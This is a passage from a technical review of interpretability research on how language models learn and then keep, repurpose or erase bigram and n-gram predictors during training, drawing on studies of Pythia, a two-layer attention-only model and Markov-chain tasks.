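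By the definitions used here, such a neuron would be partly retained and partly repurposed. The suggestion is plausible, but Chang and Bergen offer it as one possible explanation, and the same decline could have other causes. The embeddings and unembeddings change throughout training, and each subnetwork has to work with the ones at its own checkpoint. Even if the first layer stayed exactly the same, the subnetwork could still need more weights elsewhere to fit a changed unembedding. Chang and Bergen raise a related possibility for the attention weights, which may serve to fit the subnetwork to the general pattern of activations in the full model.

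### The same function is not yet the same weights

Chang and Bergen trained a new mask at each checkpoint to find a bigram subnetwork, and they did not compare the masks from different checkpoints. When their section title says that bigram subnetworks "persist", this means only that a search can still find one. The only overlap they measured is between bigram and optimal subnetworks in finished models.

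The first MLP layer held the largest share of the selected weights throughout training, and also at step 0, before training began. This concentration may therefore come from the architecture and the search that selected the weights, so it isn't evidence that the same weights kept making the bigram predictions.

Suppose the bigram function depends on one set of neurons at step 4,000, and training gradually moves it to another set in the same layer while the first set takes on other functions. A new search at each checkpoint would find a good subnetwork every time, and the results would look just like those in the paper. The function would have survived, but training would have repurposed or erased the original structure.

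A simple test would be to apply the mask from step 4,000 to the weights at step 143,000 without further training. If the resulting subnetwork still predicted bigrams well, the same weights would still be sufficient for that task. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the embeddings or the scale of the activations might have changed. It would also help to compare the weights selected at the two checkpoints, provided the search was also run twice on a single checkpoint with different random seeds. If those two runs picked different weights, a small overlap between checkpoints would mean little. Chang and Bergen note that their subnetworks may not be unique and that other weights in the model could hold the same information.

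### Bigrams read straight from the weights

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, avoided the search problem by training nothing, so their method could not create a bigram predictor that the weights did not already contain. They wrote a model's computation as a sum of paths plus a remainder. For every token in the vocabulary, they then evaluated the paths that skip attention. The simplest path goes directly from embedding to unembedding, and others pass through one MLP layer. Each path scores every pair of current and next tokens.

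They applied it to checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, across 555,000 training steps. The ten highest-scoring pairs started out as nonsense and settled into common phrases by about step 200,000. The probability the model gave to frequent pairs in real text kept growing through training, long after the overall loss had nearly levelled off. So in a model seven times the size of Pythia 1B, later training kept refining the bigram scores rather than discarding them.

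Scores for individual pairs changed in different ways. The score for "at least" rose very high and then fell, perhaps because the model had learned how many other words can follow "at", while the score for "make sure" was still rising at the end. A falling score could therefore reflect an improvement in the bigram predictor rather than damage to it. The method's main weakness is that it examines paths in isolation. Chen and colleagues say that their expansions do not strictly approximate the model, and a path can contain good bigram scores even if other paths override them in the output.

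*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on the residual stream activations of Pythia 410M and 1B at 19 checkpoints. Each probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict the log-probability of a token under a unigram, bigram or trigram model. The bigram and trigram probes were tested on combinations absent from their training data, so memorising particular pairs would not have helped. The full models' outputs came closest to the unigram distribution at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger, and then moved away, but the probes stayed about as accurate as before.

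These probes recover less information than a bigram predictor contains. They estimate a single number, the log-probability of the token the model has just read given the token before it, whereas a bigram predictor needs a probability for every possible next token. The result shows that information about n-gram frequency remains available inside the model, but it does not show that the earlier bigram predictor is still there.

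Wang and colleagues also measured how sensitive the loss is to changes in the activations along each probe's direction, compared with a control probe trained on random labels. For the bigram probe, sensitivity was above the control in at least 90% of the combinations of layer and checkpoint from step 64 on. For most of the n-gram probes, it tended to rise late in training. Later layers therefore make some use of these directions, since changes along a direction they ignored would not affect the loss. Wang and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the model uses n-gram probabilities, because a probe's direction can also carry other information that correlates with them.

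### N-gram rules and token frequency in the output

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared the predictions of a 160-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories with those of n-gram rules drawn from its training text. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens, and can keep a token, drop it or ignore its identity. The best-fitting rule had the same top prediction as the model for 79% of tokens, and for 68% with a larger model trained on Wikipedia. With only one token of context, which leaves little beyond unigrams and bigrams, agreement on the stories was 30%.

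Nguyen looked at the model's prediction for each token and then chose the best-fitting rule from several hundred candidates. He says these rules describe the predictions without explaining them. A single fixed rule, which always uses the longest matching context of up to seven tokens, agreed with the model only 57% of the time. During training, the model's predictions moved away from the rules with short contexts and kept getting closer to those with six or seven tokens.

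Another of Nguyen's experiments bears more directly on forgetting. He trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the stories ten times, until it overfitted, and measured its loss when it could see only the last few tokens. With two to seven tokens of context, the loss eventually rose, even on training text. Wider context cannot have misled the model here. Nguyen concludes that the model was losing shorter patterns because it was memorising long passages. It may instead have kept the shorter patterns but become overconfident, treating a few familiar words as the start of a memorised passage. Ten passes over a small dataset are also an extreme test, and he does not report the same rise for a single token of context, which is the bigram case.

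The clearest evidence that a fully trained model still uses low-order statistics concerns unigrams. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia 410M that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. A neuron that adds c · log f to the logit of a token with frequency f multiplies that token's probability by f^c, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If one token is 100 times as common as another, c = 0.1 increases the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of about 1.6.

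To test the neurons, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each one at its average activation and measured the change in loss. They then restored the part of the logits that lies along the frequency direction and measured again. Much of the effect disappeared, so these neurons act on the output through token frequency. This result is more specific than the collapse that follows removing a bigram subnetwork. The team found similar neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B.

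The neurons appear to regulate confidence. When Pythia 410M is uncertain, its predictions lie closer to the unigram distribution, and one neuron that Stolfo and colleagues studied in detail moves them in that direction. It suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. This role differs from that of unigram statistics at the start of training, when the model has little else to predict from. Stolfo and colleagues examined only finished models, so these neurons could have developed from the early unigram predictor or formed later to correct for it.

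## From bigrams to induction heads in a two-layer language model

Researchers can rarely tell from a model's final weights where a component came from, so they have to follow it through training. They have done this in unusual detail for the very small language model whose bigram score Hoogland and colleagues measured. It has two layers of eight attention heads each, no MLP layers and 3,355,016 parameters. Training lasted 50,000 steps and covered about 5 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every ten steps. Papers from 2024 and 2025 then examined the same run head by head.

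The architecture comes from a 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues, which first described the induction-head transition. They found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, and that in-context learning improves sharply at the same time. *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a 2026 survey, describes this shared timing as one of their six lines of evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning. The timing shows when the transition happens, but not what the heads were doing before it.

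### The local learning coefficient

Some changes inside a model hardly show in its loss curve. To find them, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set for the model to perform as well as it does. Let w* be a setting of the weights at which the loss is as low as it gets nearby, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, this volume behaves like

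V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant and m is a second geometric quantity that equals 1 in simple cases. When m is 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^−λ. So λ is the number of extra bits of precision that it takes to halve the excess loss.

Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is a² + b². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1, and each weight contributes 1/2. If b stops affecting the loss, the area shrinks only in proportion to √ε, and λ falls to 1/2. If the loss is a² + b⁴, b still affects the loss, but less sharply near zero, and λ is 3/4. Making the loss steeper, as in 100a² + b², changes only the constant c and leaves λ at 1.

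A weight that has no effect on the loss therefore adds nothing to λ, even if someone could still recover an old function from it. λ can fall when earlier structure becomes unused or when training erases it, so a fall in λ alone is not enough to determine which happened.

No one can compute V(ε) for three million weights, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ with a random walk. It starts at the checkpoint, takes noisy steps that favour low loss, and has a pull back towards its starting point. The estimate is

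λ̂ = nβ · (average loss along the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

where nβ is a fixed scale. If many directions are harmless, the walk stays at low loss and the estimate is small. Strictly, λ exists only at a minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is not at one. The estimates were stable all the same, and Hoogland and colleagues call the reason an open problem.

Their use of the coefficient to divide training into stages comes from Bayesian statistics. With n training examples, a region of weights has a free energy of about

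F ≈ n · loss + λ · log n

and the region with the lowest F holds most of the probability. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another, but a λ that is 50 higher. The simpler solution wins until 0.01n exceeds 50 log n, at about 54,500 examples, and then the more complex one abruptly takes over. By analogy, λ should be level while training stays near one kind of solution and should change on the way to the next. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve of λ̂ and put a stage boundary wherever its slope came close to zero.

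Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so this argument motivates the method but does not prove that it works. The exact stage boundaries also depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and the threshold for a flat slope. The better argument for the method is that four of the five stages it found coincide with changes that Hoogland and colleagues measured in other ways.

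### Four stages in 17,000 steps

The first stage ends at step 900, when the model's predictions are closest to bigram frequencies. The vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so the tokenizer splits many ordinary words into pairs, such as "ab" and "out" for "about". Hoogland and colleagues think this made the end of the bigram stage more prominent than it would be with a larger vocabulary. They also trained a one-layer model, which reached its best bigram score at the same step, so the second layer seems to play no special role in this stage.

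In the second stage, up to step 6,500, the model starts to use token positions and learns common n-grams. Hoogland and colleagues set the positional embedding, the weights that encode where each token stands, to zero at successive checkpoints. This had almost no effect on the loss before step 900 but increased it afterwards. They also compared the loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-grams with the loss at the same position in ordinary text. The model improved much faster on common n-grams of three and four tokens than on text in general. Many of these n-grams are single words split into tokens, such as "Linux" split into "L", "in" and "ux". The one-layer model began the same improvements at the same step.

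Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token. Their previous-token scores on random sequences, which contain no familiar phrases, keep rising in the fourth stage, from step 8,500 to about 17,000. In that stage, two second-layer heads begin to match repeated tokens, which completes the induction circuit. In-context learning, measured as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, appears at the same time. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the remaining 33,000 steps. The first four stages appeared in all five of their training runs, which used different random seeds.

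### Connections that form early

The future members of the induction circuit begin to connect well before it works. To measure how far an induction head's keys draw on what a previous-token head writes, Hoogland and colleagues computed a K-composition score from the weights,

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV describes what the first-layer head reads and writes, W_QK describes how the second-layer head compares queries with keys, and ‖·‖ is the overall size of a matrix. If the first head wrote along a single direction and the second head's keys read along a single direction, the score would be the cosine of the angle between them.

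The scores between future previous-token heads and future induction heads began to rise during the n-gram stage. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) date the start of the rise to around step 2,000 and a much steeper rise to about step 8,500 onward. Some first-layer heads also already attended slightly more to the previous token, although Hoogland and colleagues describe the attention patterns as unchanged at this point.

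*Embryology of a Language Model* adds a second sign of early preparation, from a different measurement. Wang, Baker and colleagues estimated a susceptibility for each head and each token in its context. Roughly, they made small random changes to the head's weights and checked whether changes that harm the model in general harm the prediction of that token even more. If so, the susceptibility is negative and the head helps predict the token, while a positive susceptibility means the head hinders that prediction, perhaps by favouring an alternative. Each token gets 16 numbers, one per head, and the UMAP method places tokens with similar numbers close together on a map.

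At step 900, the heads have hardly begun to specialise. They mostly support or oppose a token together, so a single direction accounts for 98.8% of the variation in these numbers. Induction helps with uncommon pairs that occur twice in a text. These pairs are still scattered across the map at step 9,000 but have separated from other tokens by step 17,500. Their average susceptibility begins to change much earlier, around step 2,000, about when the K-composition scores begin to rise. These averages do not depend on UMAP, which can distort distances.

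This timing suggests that the n-gram stage prepares the model for induction, but there are other explanations. A key that contains the previous token also helps with n-gram prediction, since the best guess after "P y th" depends on more than the "th". The early connections may have formed for that purpose and later become part of the induction circuit. In that case the circuit did build on n-gram structure, although it might have formed just as well without it.

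Alternatively, n-gram prediction and induction may both depend on positional information that the model learns after step 900. A previous-token head has to identify the adjacent token, and so does a head that predicts n-grams from their last few tokens. By step 6,400, the positional embeddings lay close to a line, with 94% of their variance in one direction, which makes it easier to attend to nearby tokens. If both depend on position, induction may not build on n-grams, and the model may just have used positional information for n-grams first.

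Separating these explanations would require another training run in which the model learns to use position but has no common n-grams to learn. Hoogland and colleagues did not attempt this.

### Heads that changed roles

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the coefficient to follow single heads. They isolated the complexity of one head by holding all the weights outside it fixed, and found its complexity with respect to a particular kind of data by changing the text on which they measured the loss.

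They also worked out each head's role by ablation. They replaced the head's output with its average, found the 1,000 tokens, across 100,000 sequences, whose loss rose most, and looked for patterns among them. By the end of training, 11 of the 16 heads mainly predicted memorised sequences, either n-grams or sequences with gaps such as "neither … nor". Heads are labelled by layer and then by head number, both counted from zero. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 attended to the previous token, and 1:6 and 1:7 were induction heads. Head 0:5 attended to the current token, though Wang, Hoogland and colleagues do not fully understand why.

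When a clustering algorithm grouped the heads by how their complexity changed over training, the groups largely matched these roles. In the second layer, the memorising heads were more complex than the induction heads, and those with more memorised sequences tended to have higher coefficients. This makes sense because each memorised phrase requires storing more information, while induction needs only one rule. Of the two induction heads, 1:7 formed several thousand steps before 1:6, which became more important for code and punctuation.

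The model as a whole therefore kept a large stock of n-grams after it had learned induction. Several individual heads, however, had different roles at step 8,500 and at the end of training:

| Head | Around step 8,500 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1 and 0:4 | simple n-grams | attend to the previous token |
| 0:7 | word pieces, as in "Fitzgerald" and "transactions" | helps to close brackets and quotations |
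| 0:0 | runs of spaces; "ago" after time spans | common phrases; "ago" only inside words such as "Santiago" |
| 1:0 | no apparent part in "ago" | "ago" after time spans |
| 1:6 and 1:7 | simple memorised sequences | induction |

All four heads of the finished induction circuit had thus predicted memorised sequences earlier, so they were repurposed by the definitions used here. This is more specific evidence of repurposing than the layer-wide test by Singh and colleagues. The model could also predict "years ago" at both checkpoints but relied on a different head each time, which is a real example of the kind of move that was only hypothetical for the bigram predictor.

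The ablations leave some doubt about how complete these changes were, because the lists contain on average only one token per hundred sequences. A word such as "Fitzgerald" could drop off the list for 0:7 because the head had become much more important for brackets, even if it still helped a little with the word. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues also did not search the final weights of 0:7 for its old n-grams, so these may be unused, erased or weakly retained.

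The susceptibilities give some indirect evidence about the heads that went on memorising. At the end of training, the induction circuit supports the repeated pairs, while the rest of the network tends to oppose them. Wang, Baker and colleagues counted only pairs whose second token follows the first at most 5% of the time overall, so a head that predicts from memorised phrases should usually favour some other token. We would therefore expect this opposition if those heads still predicted from memorised phrases alongside the new circuit, much as the bigram term in the "York" example went on favouring "City".

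### Memorising heads in a supporting role

Some first-layer heads seem to have moved from predicting phrases to supplying information to the second layer. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues tested this on the second-layer head 1:5, which closes brackets and quotations. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer memorising heads with averages, but only in the input to 1:5, so the heads could still affect the model through every other route. This raised the loss on sentences with nested brackets, starting at about the point in training when they expected the heads to change roles. It also raised the loss on simple brackets in the fourth stage, but only slightly by the end of training.

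The finished mechanism for nested brackets therefore depends on first-layer heads that earlier predicted simple phrases. However, it depends on what those heads do now, and the experiment does not show that predicting phrases made them better suited to their current role. A first-layer head without that history might have worked equally well.

Wang, Baker and colleagues found that heads take on different roles from run to run, although the overall arrangement of tokens on the map was very similar in all four runs they compared. Some variation in roles is inevitable because heads within a layer are interchangeable before training. The maps also show that space characters split off into a group of their own, which earlier work on this model had missed. The group is ordered by how many spaces come before each character, which suggests that the model learned to count spaces. The split begins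 at around step 1,000, but no one has worked out the mechanism, which may involve many heads. The researchers caution that the small vocabulary probably makes spaces more prominent than they would be in other models, and that their method is untested on larger models.

### A fall in measured complexity

Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the local learning coefficient of the whole model falls while the previous-token heads are forming, although a model acquiring a new circuit might be expected to become more complex. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may involve interactions between heads, but they say that its mechanism is not fully clear and that existing theories of neural network development do not account for it. Those theories mostly describe steps towards greater complexity. The free-energy formula allows a fall, since a lower λ at the same loss also lowers F, but it does not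 explain why the fall happens at this point. In a separate transformer that they trained on linear regression, many weights shrank towards zero as the coefficient fell, which they offer as part of the explanation for the fall in that model.

The coefficient of the one-layer language model also fell, between steps 400 and 900. That model cannot form the two-layer induction circuit, so the coefficient can fall without one. A small bump in the loss followed the fall in both models.

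The head-by-head measurements suggest one possible cause of the fall in the whole model's coefficient. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used a one-layer model's predictions as a stand-in for simple phrases, and estimated how much complexity each head used to match them. From the third stage on, this amount fell in the first-layer memorising heads while still rising in the second layer. They infer that the first-layer heads were losing simple phrases as they took on their supporting role. If the weights that had stored those phrases no longer affected the loss, the coefficient would fall. This explanation fits the timing, but no one has shown that it accounts for the model-wide fall.

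Further runs make the fall look less important to induction. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trained three more models in the same way, and in some of their runs the whole model's coefficient never had a falling stage. The memorising heads' coefficients still always began to decline after the n-gram stage, and every run produced at least one previous-token head and one induction head. Hoogland and colleagues had found the falling stage in all five of their runs. The disagreement may come from different settings for the random walk, which Wang, Hoogland and colleagues suspect also shifted some of their other stage boundaries. If the runs without a fall are reliable, the induction circuit can form without any overall drop in complexity.

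## Markov chain tasks, where a simple solution can delay a better one

The two-layer language model learned n-grams before induction. Ordinary text always contains common n-grams, so nobody could check whether induction would have formed sooner or later without them. With artificial data, researchers can remove the simple pattern and train again. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* using random Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. They found evidence that the simple solution may delay learning of the better one.

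### From counting tokens to counting pairs

For each training sequence, Edelman and colleagues drew a new random table of transition probabilities for a Markov chain with k possible tokens, then sampled 100 tokens from the chain. Memorising one table doesn't help with the next sequence, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the current sequence. Most of the experiments used two or three possible tokens and a very small transformer with two attention layers, no MLPs and a hidden dimension of 16.

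"Unigram" and "bigram" therefore refer here to counts within the current sequence, whereas in the earlier cases they referred to frequencies in the training text. Suppose the sequence so far is 0 1 0 1 0. A unigram predictor counts two 1s among five tokens. Adding 1 to the count of each token, to allow for the small sample, gives "1" a probability of (2 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 3/7. A bigram predictor considers only what followed the earlier 0s and uses the rule

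(c + 1) / (N + k)

where N is the number of times some token has followed a 0, and c is the number of times that token was a 1. Both are 2 here, so the probability is 3/4. For pairs this rule is very nearly the best possible estimate. For single tokens it is only a convenient approximation, because the long-run token frequencies of a random chain have no simple formula.

The models' predictions start out uniform and soon approach the unigram rule. After a long plateau, the loss drops again and the predictions approach the bigram rule. By then the two layers form an induction circuit, which here averages over all its matches. One-layer models never got noticeably beyond the unigram level, even with eight times as much training.

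Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced these stages with ten tokens and a larger model (two layers with MLPs and a 64-dimensional residual stream). They replaced what passes along each connection with its average and measured the effect on the predictions. On the unigram plateau, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and the first MLP layer turns that average into a prediction. After the transition, the first attention layer attends to the previous token, and the first MLP layer passes the result to the second attention layer. Training therefore repurposes both components, and these measurements are better evidence of that than the model's outputs alone. Gibson and colleagues did not test whether the old token count could still be recovered from the later weights.

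### Two settings of the same weights

To see what has to change, Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to a minimal model with a vector v and a matrix W. At position p, the score of token i is

score(i) = Σ_t 1{x_t = i} · Σ_s v_(t−s+1) · W(x_p, x_s)

where t runs over positions up to p, s runs over positions up to t, and 1{x_t = i} is 1 if the token at position t is i and 0 otherwise. The vector v plays the part of the first layer: v_1 is the weight on the token at position t itself, and v_2 the weight on the token before it. W plays the part of the second layer and scores how well the token found there matches the current token x_p.

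| Weights | Unigram solution | Bigram solution | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_1 | 1 | 0 | undo |
| v_2 | 0 | 1 | build |
| diagonal of W | 1 | 1 | keep |
| rest of W | 1 | 0 | remove |

All other entries of v are zero in both solutions. For the sequence 0 1 0 1 0, the unigram setting gives "0" a score of 3 and "1" a score of 2, which are their counts. The bigram setting gives "0" a score of 0 and "1" a score of 2, because a 1 followed both of the earlier 0s. So the second layer's weights need refining, since the diagonal was already right, but the first layer's weights have to move to a different position.

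Neither change helps much without the other. If only v changes, the model still counts single tokens but leaves out the first one in the sequence. If only W changes, it counts occurrences of the current token and so always predicts a repeat. Looking one token back helps only when the second layer can tell a match from a mismatch.

By the definitions used here, the bigram setting has erased the token count, because its weights respond to a token only when the current token came right before it. But Edelman and colleagues constructed both solutions in the table by hand. When they trained the minimal model, it spent little or no time at the unigram solution, even though it can represent that solution. The table shows what a model would have to undo to move from the unigram solution to the bigram one, rather than what happened during training.

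### Chains in which token counts carry no information

Edelman and colleagues changed the training data to find out whether the unigram solution helps or hinders learning the bigram solution. In a two-token chain where each token follows itself with the same probability, both tokens are equally common in the long run, whatever that probability is, so a unigram predictor does no better than guessing. The team trained transformers on a range of chains, from nearly balanced ones like this to ones in which the previous token hardly matters, and tested them all on the original random chains. The models trained on data with little unigram signal reached the bigram solution much faster and without a long plateau.

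This result counts against the idea that the unigram stage is necessary, since the models did well on ordinary chains after training in which token counts were almost useless. It is weaker evidence that the unigram solution caused the delay, because the previous token is also more informative in the balanced chains, and that alone could speed up learning. The squared difference between the probability of a 1 after a 0 and the probability of a 1 after a 1 averages 1/3 in perfectly balanced chains, compared with 1/6 in the original chains, where the two probabilities are independent random numbers.

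Edelman and colleagues conclude only that the simple solution "may delay" the better one. A cleaner experiment would keep the pair statistics equally strong in both conditions, or leave the data unchanged and prevent the model from using token counts.

### Why the first layer learns late

Their explanation for the delay comes from the gradients of the minimal model. They start with two tokens and with all the entries of v and W equal, and compute the first two steps of training. In the first step, the diagonal entries of W grow about four times as fast as the others, so the second layer already moves in the right direction. The first layer receives much less guidance. For a sequence of t tokens, the main part of the push on v_j is proportional to

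(t − j + 1)(t − j + 2) / 2

which is largest at j = 1 and falls smoothly from there. With 100 tokens it is 5,050 for v_1 and 4,950 for v_2, so nothing marks out v_2 as the entry that matters. Only in the second step, when W has begun to favour matches, does v_2 outgrow the rest.

If W changes slowly, because v starts out small or the learning rate is low, v_1 keeps its lead while W stays nearly uniform, which is the unigram solution. The unfinished second layer thus slows the first layer and pushes it towards the simpler rule. For perfectly balanced chains, the main part of the push on v disappears, and the rest no longer favours v_1.

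Edelman and colleagues believe something similar happens in the full transformer. Their calculation covers only two tokens and two steps, and it uses a margin loss instead of the usual cross-entropy. The minimal model also mostly doesn't show the plateau it is meant to explain. But they did find one of the model's odder predictions in real transformers. Shortly before the bigram solution forms, the first layer begins to attend more to tokens an odd number of positions back, such as three, although only the token one position back is useful.

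Gibson and colleagues analysed the plateau itself. They simplified a two-layer transformer until two numbers dominated its training: δ, the first layer's preference for the previous token, and β, the second layer's preference for matches. Both are zero at the unigram solution. A rough calculation suggests that the loss there changes only with the product βδ, so neither number can lower it while the other is zero. This is the same mutual dependence as between v and W. A more careful calculation, for sequences of N tokens, finds a weak push on each number separately:

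dδ/dt ≈ F / (3N)  and  dβ/dt ≈ I · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) / (3N)

F and I are positive constants that depend on the chains, and F is about 0.08 for the ten-token chains. The pushes are tiny but always point towards the bigram solution, and the loss falls steeply once δ and β are large enough.

The push on δ comes mostly from a route that carries the first layer's output straight to the prediction, one of three routes that supply the unigram estimate on the plateau. This route favours the previous token because chains tend slightly to return to where they were two steps earlier. Gibson and colleagues removed that tendency by resampling the second-to-last token. As their theory predicts, δ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. So the bigram solution builds on part of the unigram solution as it forms, but no longer uses that part once it is complete.

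In their formula, F for two tokens is the average squared difference calculated above, so it doubles from 1/6 to 1/3 on balanced chains. By this account, the first layer would get a stronger push on those chains whether or not the unigram solution is an obstacle. The theory's prediction of how the plateau lengthens with sequence length held in standard transformers trained with plain gradient descent, but more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings introduced effects it does not capture.

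### Why training lingers at partial solutions

When Edelman and colleagues made each token depend on the previous two, a model with three heads per layer also learned in stages, from unigrams to bigrams to trigrams. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, argue that training pauses at each of these partial solutions because the gradient there is almost zero. A point where the gradient is exactly zero is called stationary.

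Suppose the tokens X and Y come before the token A equally often, and the next token is B 90% of the time after XA and 10% of the time after YA. A bigram predictor uses only A, so it gives B a probability of 50% in both cases, which is 40 percentage points too low after XA and 40 too high after YA. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a weight is the average of each error times the weight's effect on the logits. If a weight affects B's logit equally in both cases, the two errors cancel and its gradient is zero. To improve on the bigram solution, the model must change a weight whose effect depends on whether X or Y came before A.

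Varre and colleagues prove that in certain constructed solutions no single weight has such an effect. Their simplified two-layer transformer has one first-layer head for each earlier token it needs to look up, and a second layer that compares the tokens found. To turn a trigram model into a bigram predictor, they switch off the head that looks two tokens back. That head then writes nothing, and the second layer does not read from the place where it would write. Changing only one of the two layers has no effect, much as with v and W.

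Varre and colleagues call these points near-stationary because the gradient vanishes completely only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. With finite sequences, the counts are imperfect estimates and a small gradient remains. The weak pushes that Gibson and colleagues found at the unigram solution are consistent with this, because they shrink as sequences grow longer.

A near-stationary point explains why training plateaus, but not necessarily why it takes longer to reach the better solution, because a run that took another route might have stalled somewhere else. The argument of Varre and colleagues also covers balanced chains, where the unigram solution is a uniform prediction, so it can't explain by itself why Edelman and colleagues saw a shorter plateau on those chains. How long training takes to leave such a point depends on the curvature of the loss and the noise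 in the gradients, which the theorem does not describe.

### One head kept and one reassigned

Varre and colleagues also trained their simplified transformer, with two first-layer heads, on sequences of 32 tokens in which each token depends on the previous two. At first, both heads attend to all earlier tokens equally. At the bigram plateau, both attend to the previous token. As the model leaves that plateau, one head shifts to the token two positions back while the other stays on the previous token, and the model now predicts like a trigram model. They report the same pattern in a more general attention-only transformer.

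The unchanged head keeps its original role, and the trigram solution depends on it. The other head is repurposed. It duplicated the first one at the plateau, which may have made it easy to reassign, though nobody tested this by removing either head. The theorem's construction would have left the second head switched off, but in training it first became part of the simple solution and had to change roles later.

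In this model, then, training undoes some of the bigram solution but keeps its core. Whether training has to undo a simple solution also depends on how the model represents it. In the minimal model, the unigram solution sets v_1 to 1, and training has to remove that weight to reach the bigram solution. In the constructions of Varre and colleagues, the model implements the unigram solution when every first-layer head is off, so training only has to switch one on to reach the bigram solution.

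The experiment does not show that the trigram solution needs a bigram stage. For chains drawn at random in this way, the token two places back is as informative as the previous one. A predictor that matched only that token would also be a partial solution, and Varre and colleagues show that it too is near-stationary under some assumptions. The model might have reached the trigram solution through that predictor instead.

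### A target that rewards both parts

A model can learn solutions in order, with plateaus, even when the simple solution has no influence on the later one. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) analyses a task with two required outputs. The first is a copy of the third-last token, a simple 4-gram rule. The second is the output of an induction head. The 4-gram part makes up α/(1 + α) of the target and the induction part 1/(1 + α), where α sets their relative weight.

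Wang, E and colleagues use a model with six trainable parameters, whose tokens are random numbers instead of words. They first train the only head in the first layer, which learns to supply the previous token, and then freeze it. In the second layer, one head attends by position and learns the 4-gram rule, while the other attends by content and learns induction. The 4-gram loss falls by at least 99% while at least 99% of the induction loss remains. A plateau follows, and then induction emerges abruptly.

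Up to a constant factor, the plateau lasts for

(1 + α)² · L · log(1/σ) / w²

where L is the length of the sequence, σ is the small initial size of the weights, and w is the strength of matching in the target. Doubling L doubles the wait. The logarithm comes from the way the content head scores a match, which is a product of a query weight and a key weight. When both are tiny, each gets a gradient in proportion to the other, so they grow exponentially from almost nothing. The position head has no such slow start.

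A larger α also lengthens the plateau, because it shrinks the induction part of the target and with it the gradient that the induction head receives. The 4-gram rule does not interfere, since the two heads train independently and each would follow the same course without the other. In the finished model, the 4-gram head still does its original job, and the induction head depends only on the first layer, which both heads read.

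The design largely guarantees this independence, since each part has its own head and output. A language model, by contrast, has a single set of logits, so a 4-gram predictor that already gets a token right reduces the error an induction head could learn from. Still, the analysis shows that a late, sudden second stage isn't in itself evidence that the first stage delayed it.

### Simple parts that speed up complex ones

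Other theoretical work describes cases where learning something simple first saves a lot of time. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) studies networks without attention that receive d random inputs, each +1 or −1. The target depends on only a few of these inputs, and the network has to find out which. One such target is the product of four inputs, z_1 z_2 z_3 z_4. Another, called a staircase, adds the shorter terms z_1, z_1 z_2 and z_1 z_2 z_3 to that product.

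For the single product, no input is informative until the network combines it with the other three, so the initial gradient contains hardly any signal about which inputs matter. In the staircase, the shortest term lets the network detect z_1 immediately. Once the network responds to z_1, the term z_1 z_2 lets it detect z_2, and so on for the longer terms.

The theory measures this with the leap, which is the largest number of new inputs that any term of the target introduces when the terms are taken in the most favourable order. The leap is 4 for the single product and 1 for the staircase. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a target with leap k takes about d^(k−1) training steps, or about d steps if k is 1. With d = 100 inputs, the staircase would take roughly 100 steps and the single product a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Adding only the term z_1 z_2 to the product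 would lower its leap to 2 and the estimate to about 100 steps. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs, two-layer networks and a modified training procedure.

During training, such a network moves from one saddle to the next. A saddle is a stationary point from which the loss still falls in some directions. The length of each plateau depends on how many new inputs the network has to find at once. The partial solutions of Varre and colleagues resemble a series of saddles, but we can't tell from a saddle-to-saddle path whether each stop was needed. In the staircase, the stops were very useful. In other models, the stages simply follow one another. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* describes a simplified attention model from 2026 in which one head at a time learns the strongest feature that no earlier head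 has learned, while the other heads hardly change. The model keeps the earlier heads, and the later ones work alongside them.

Whether features form one at a time can also depend on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of updates across directions, removes this one-at-a-time growth in simplified linear models. If the features in these models can all grow together, none of them needs an earlier one to form.

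### What decides between help and delay

Edelman and colleagues noted the contrast with the staircase results. Adding a simple term to the data sped up learning in the staircase tasks, while removing a simple signal sped it up in the Markov chain tasks. The difference lies in how the simple solution affects the gradients of the weights that the better solution needs.

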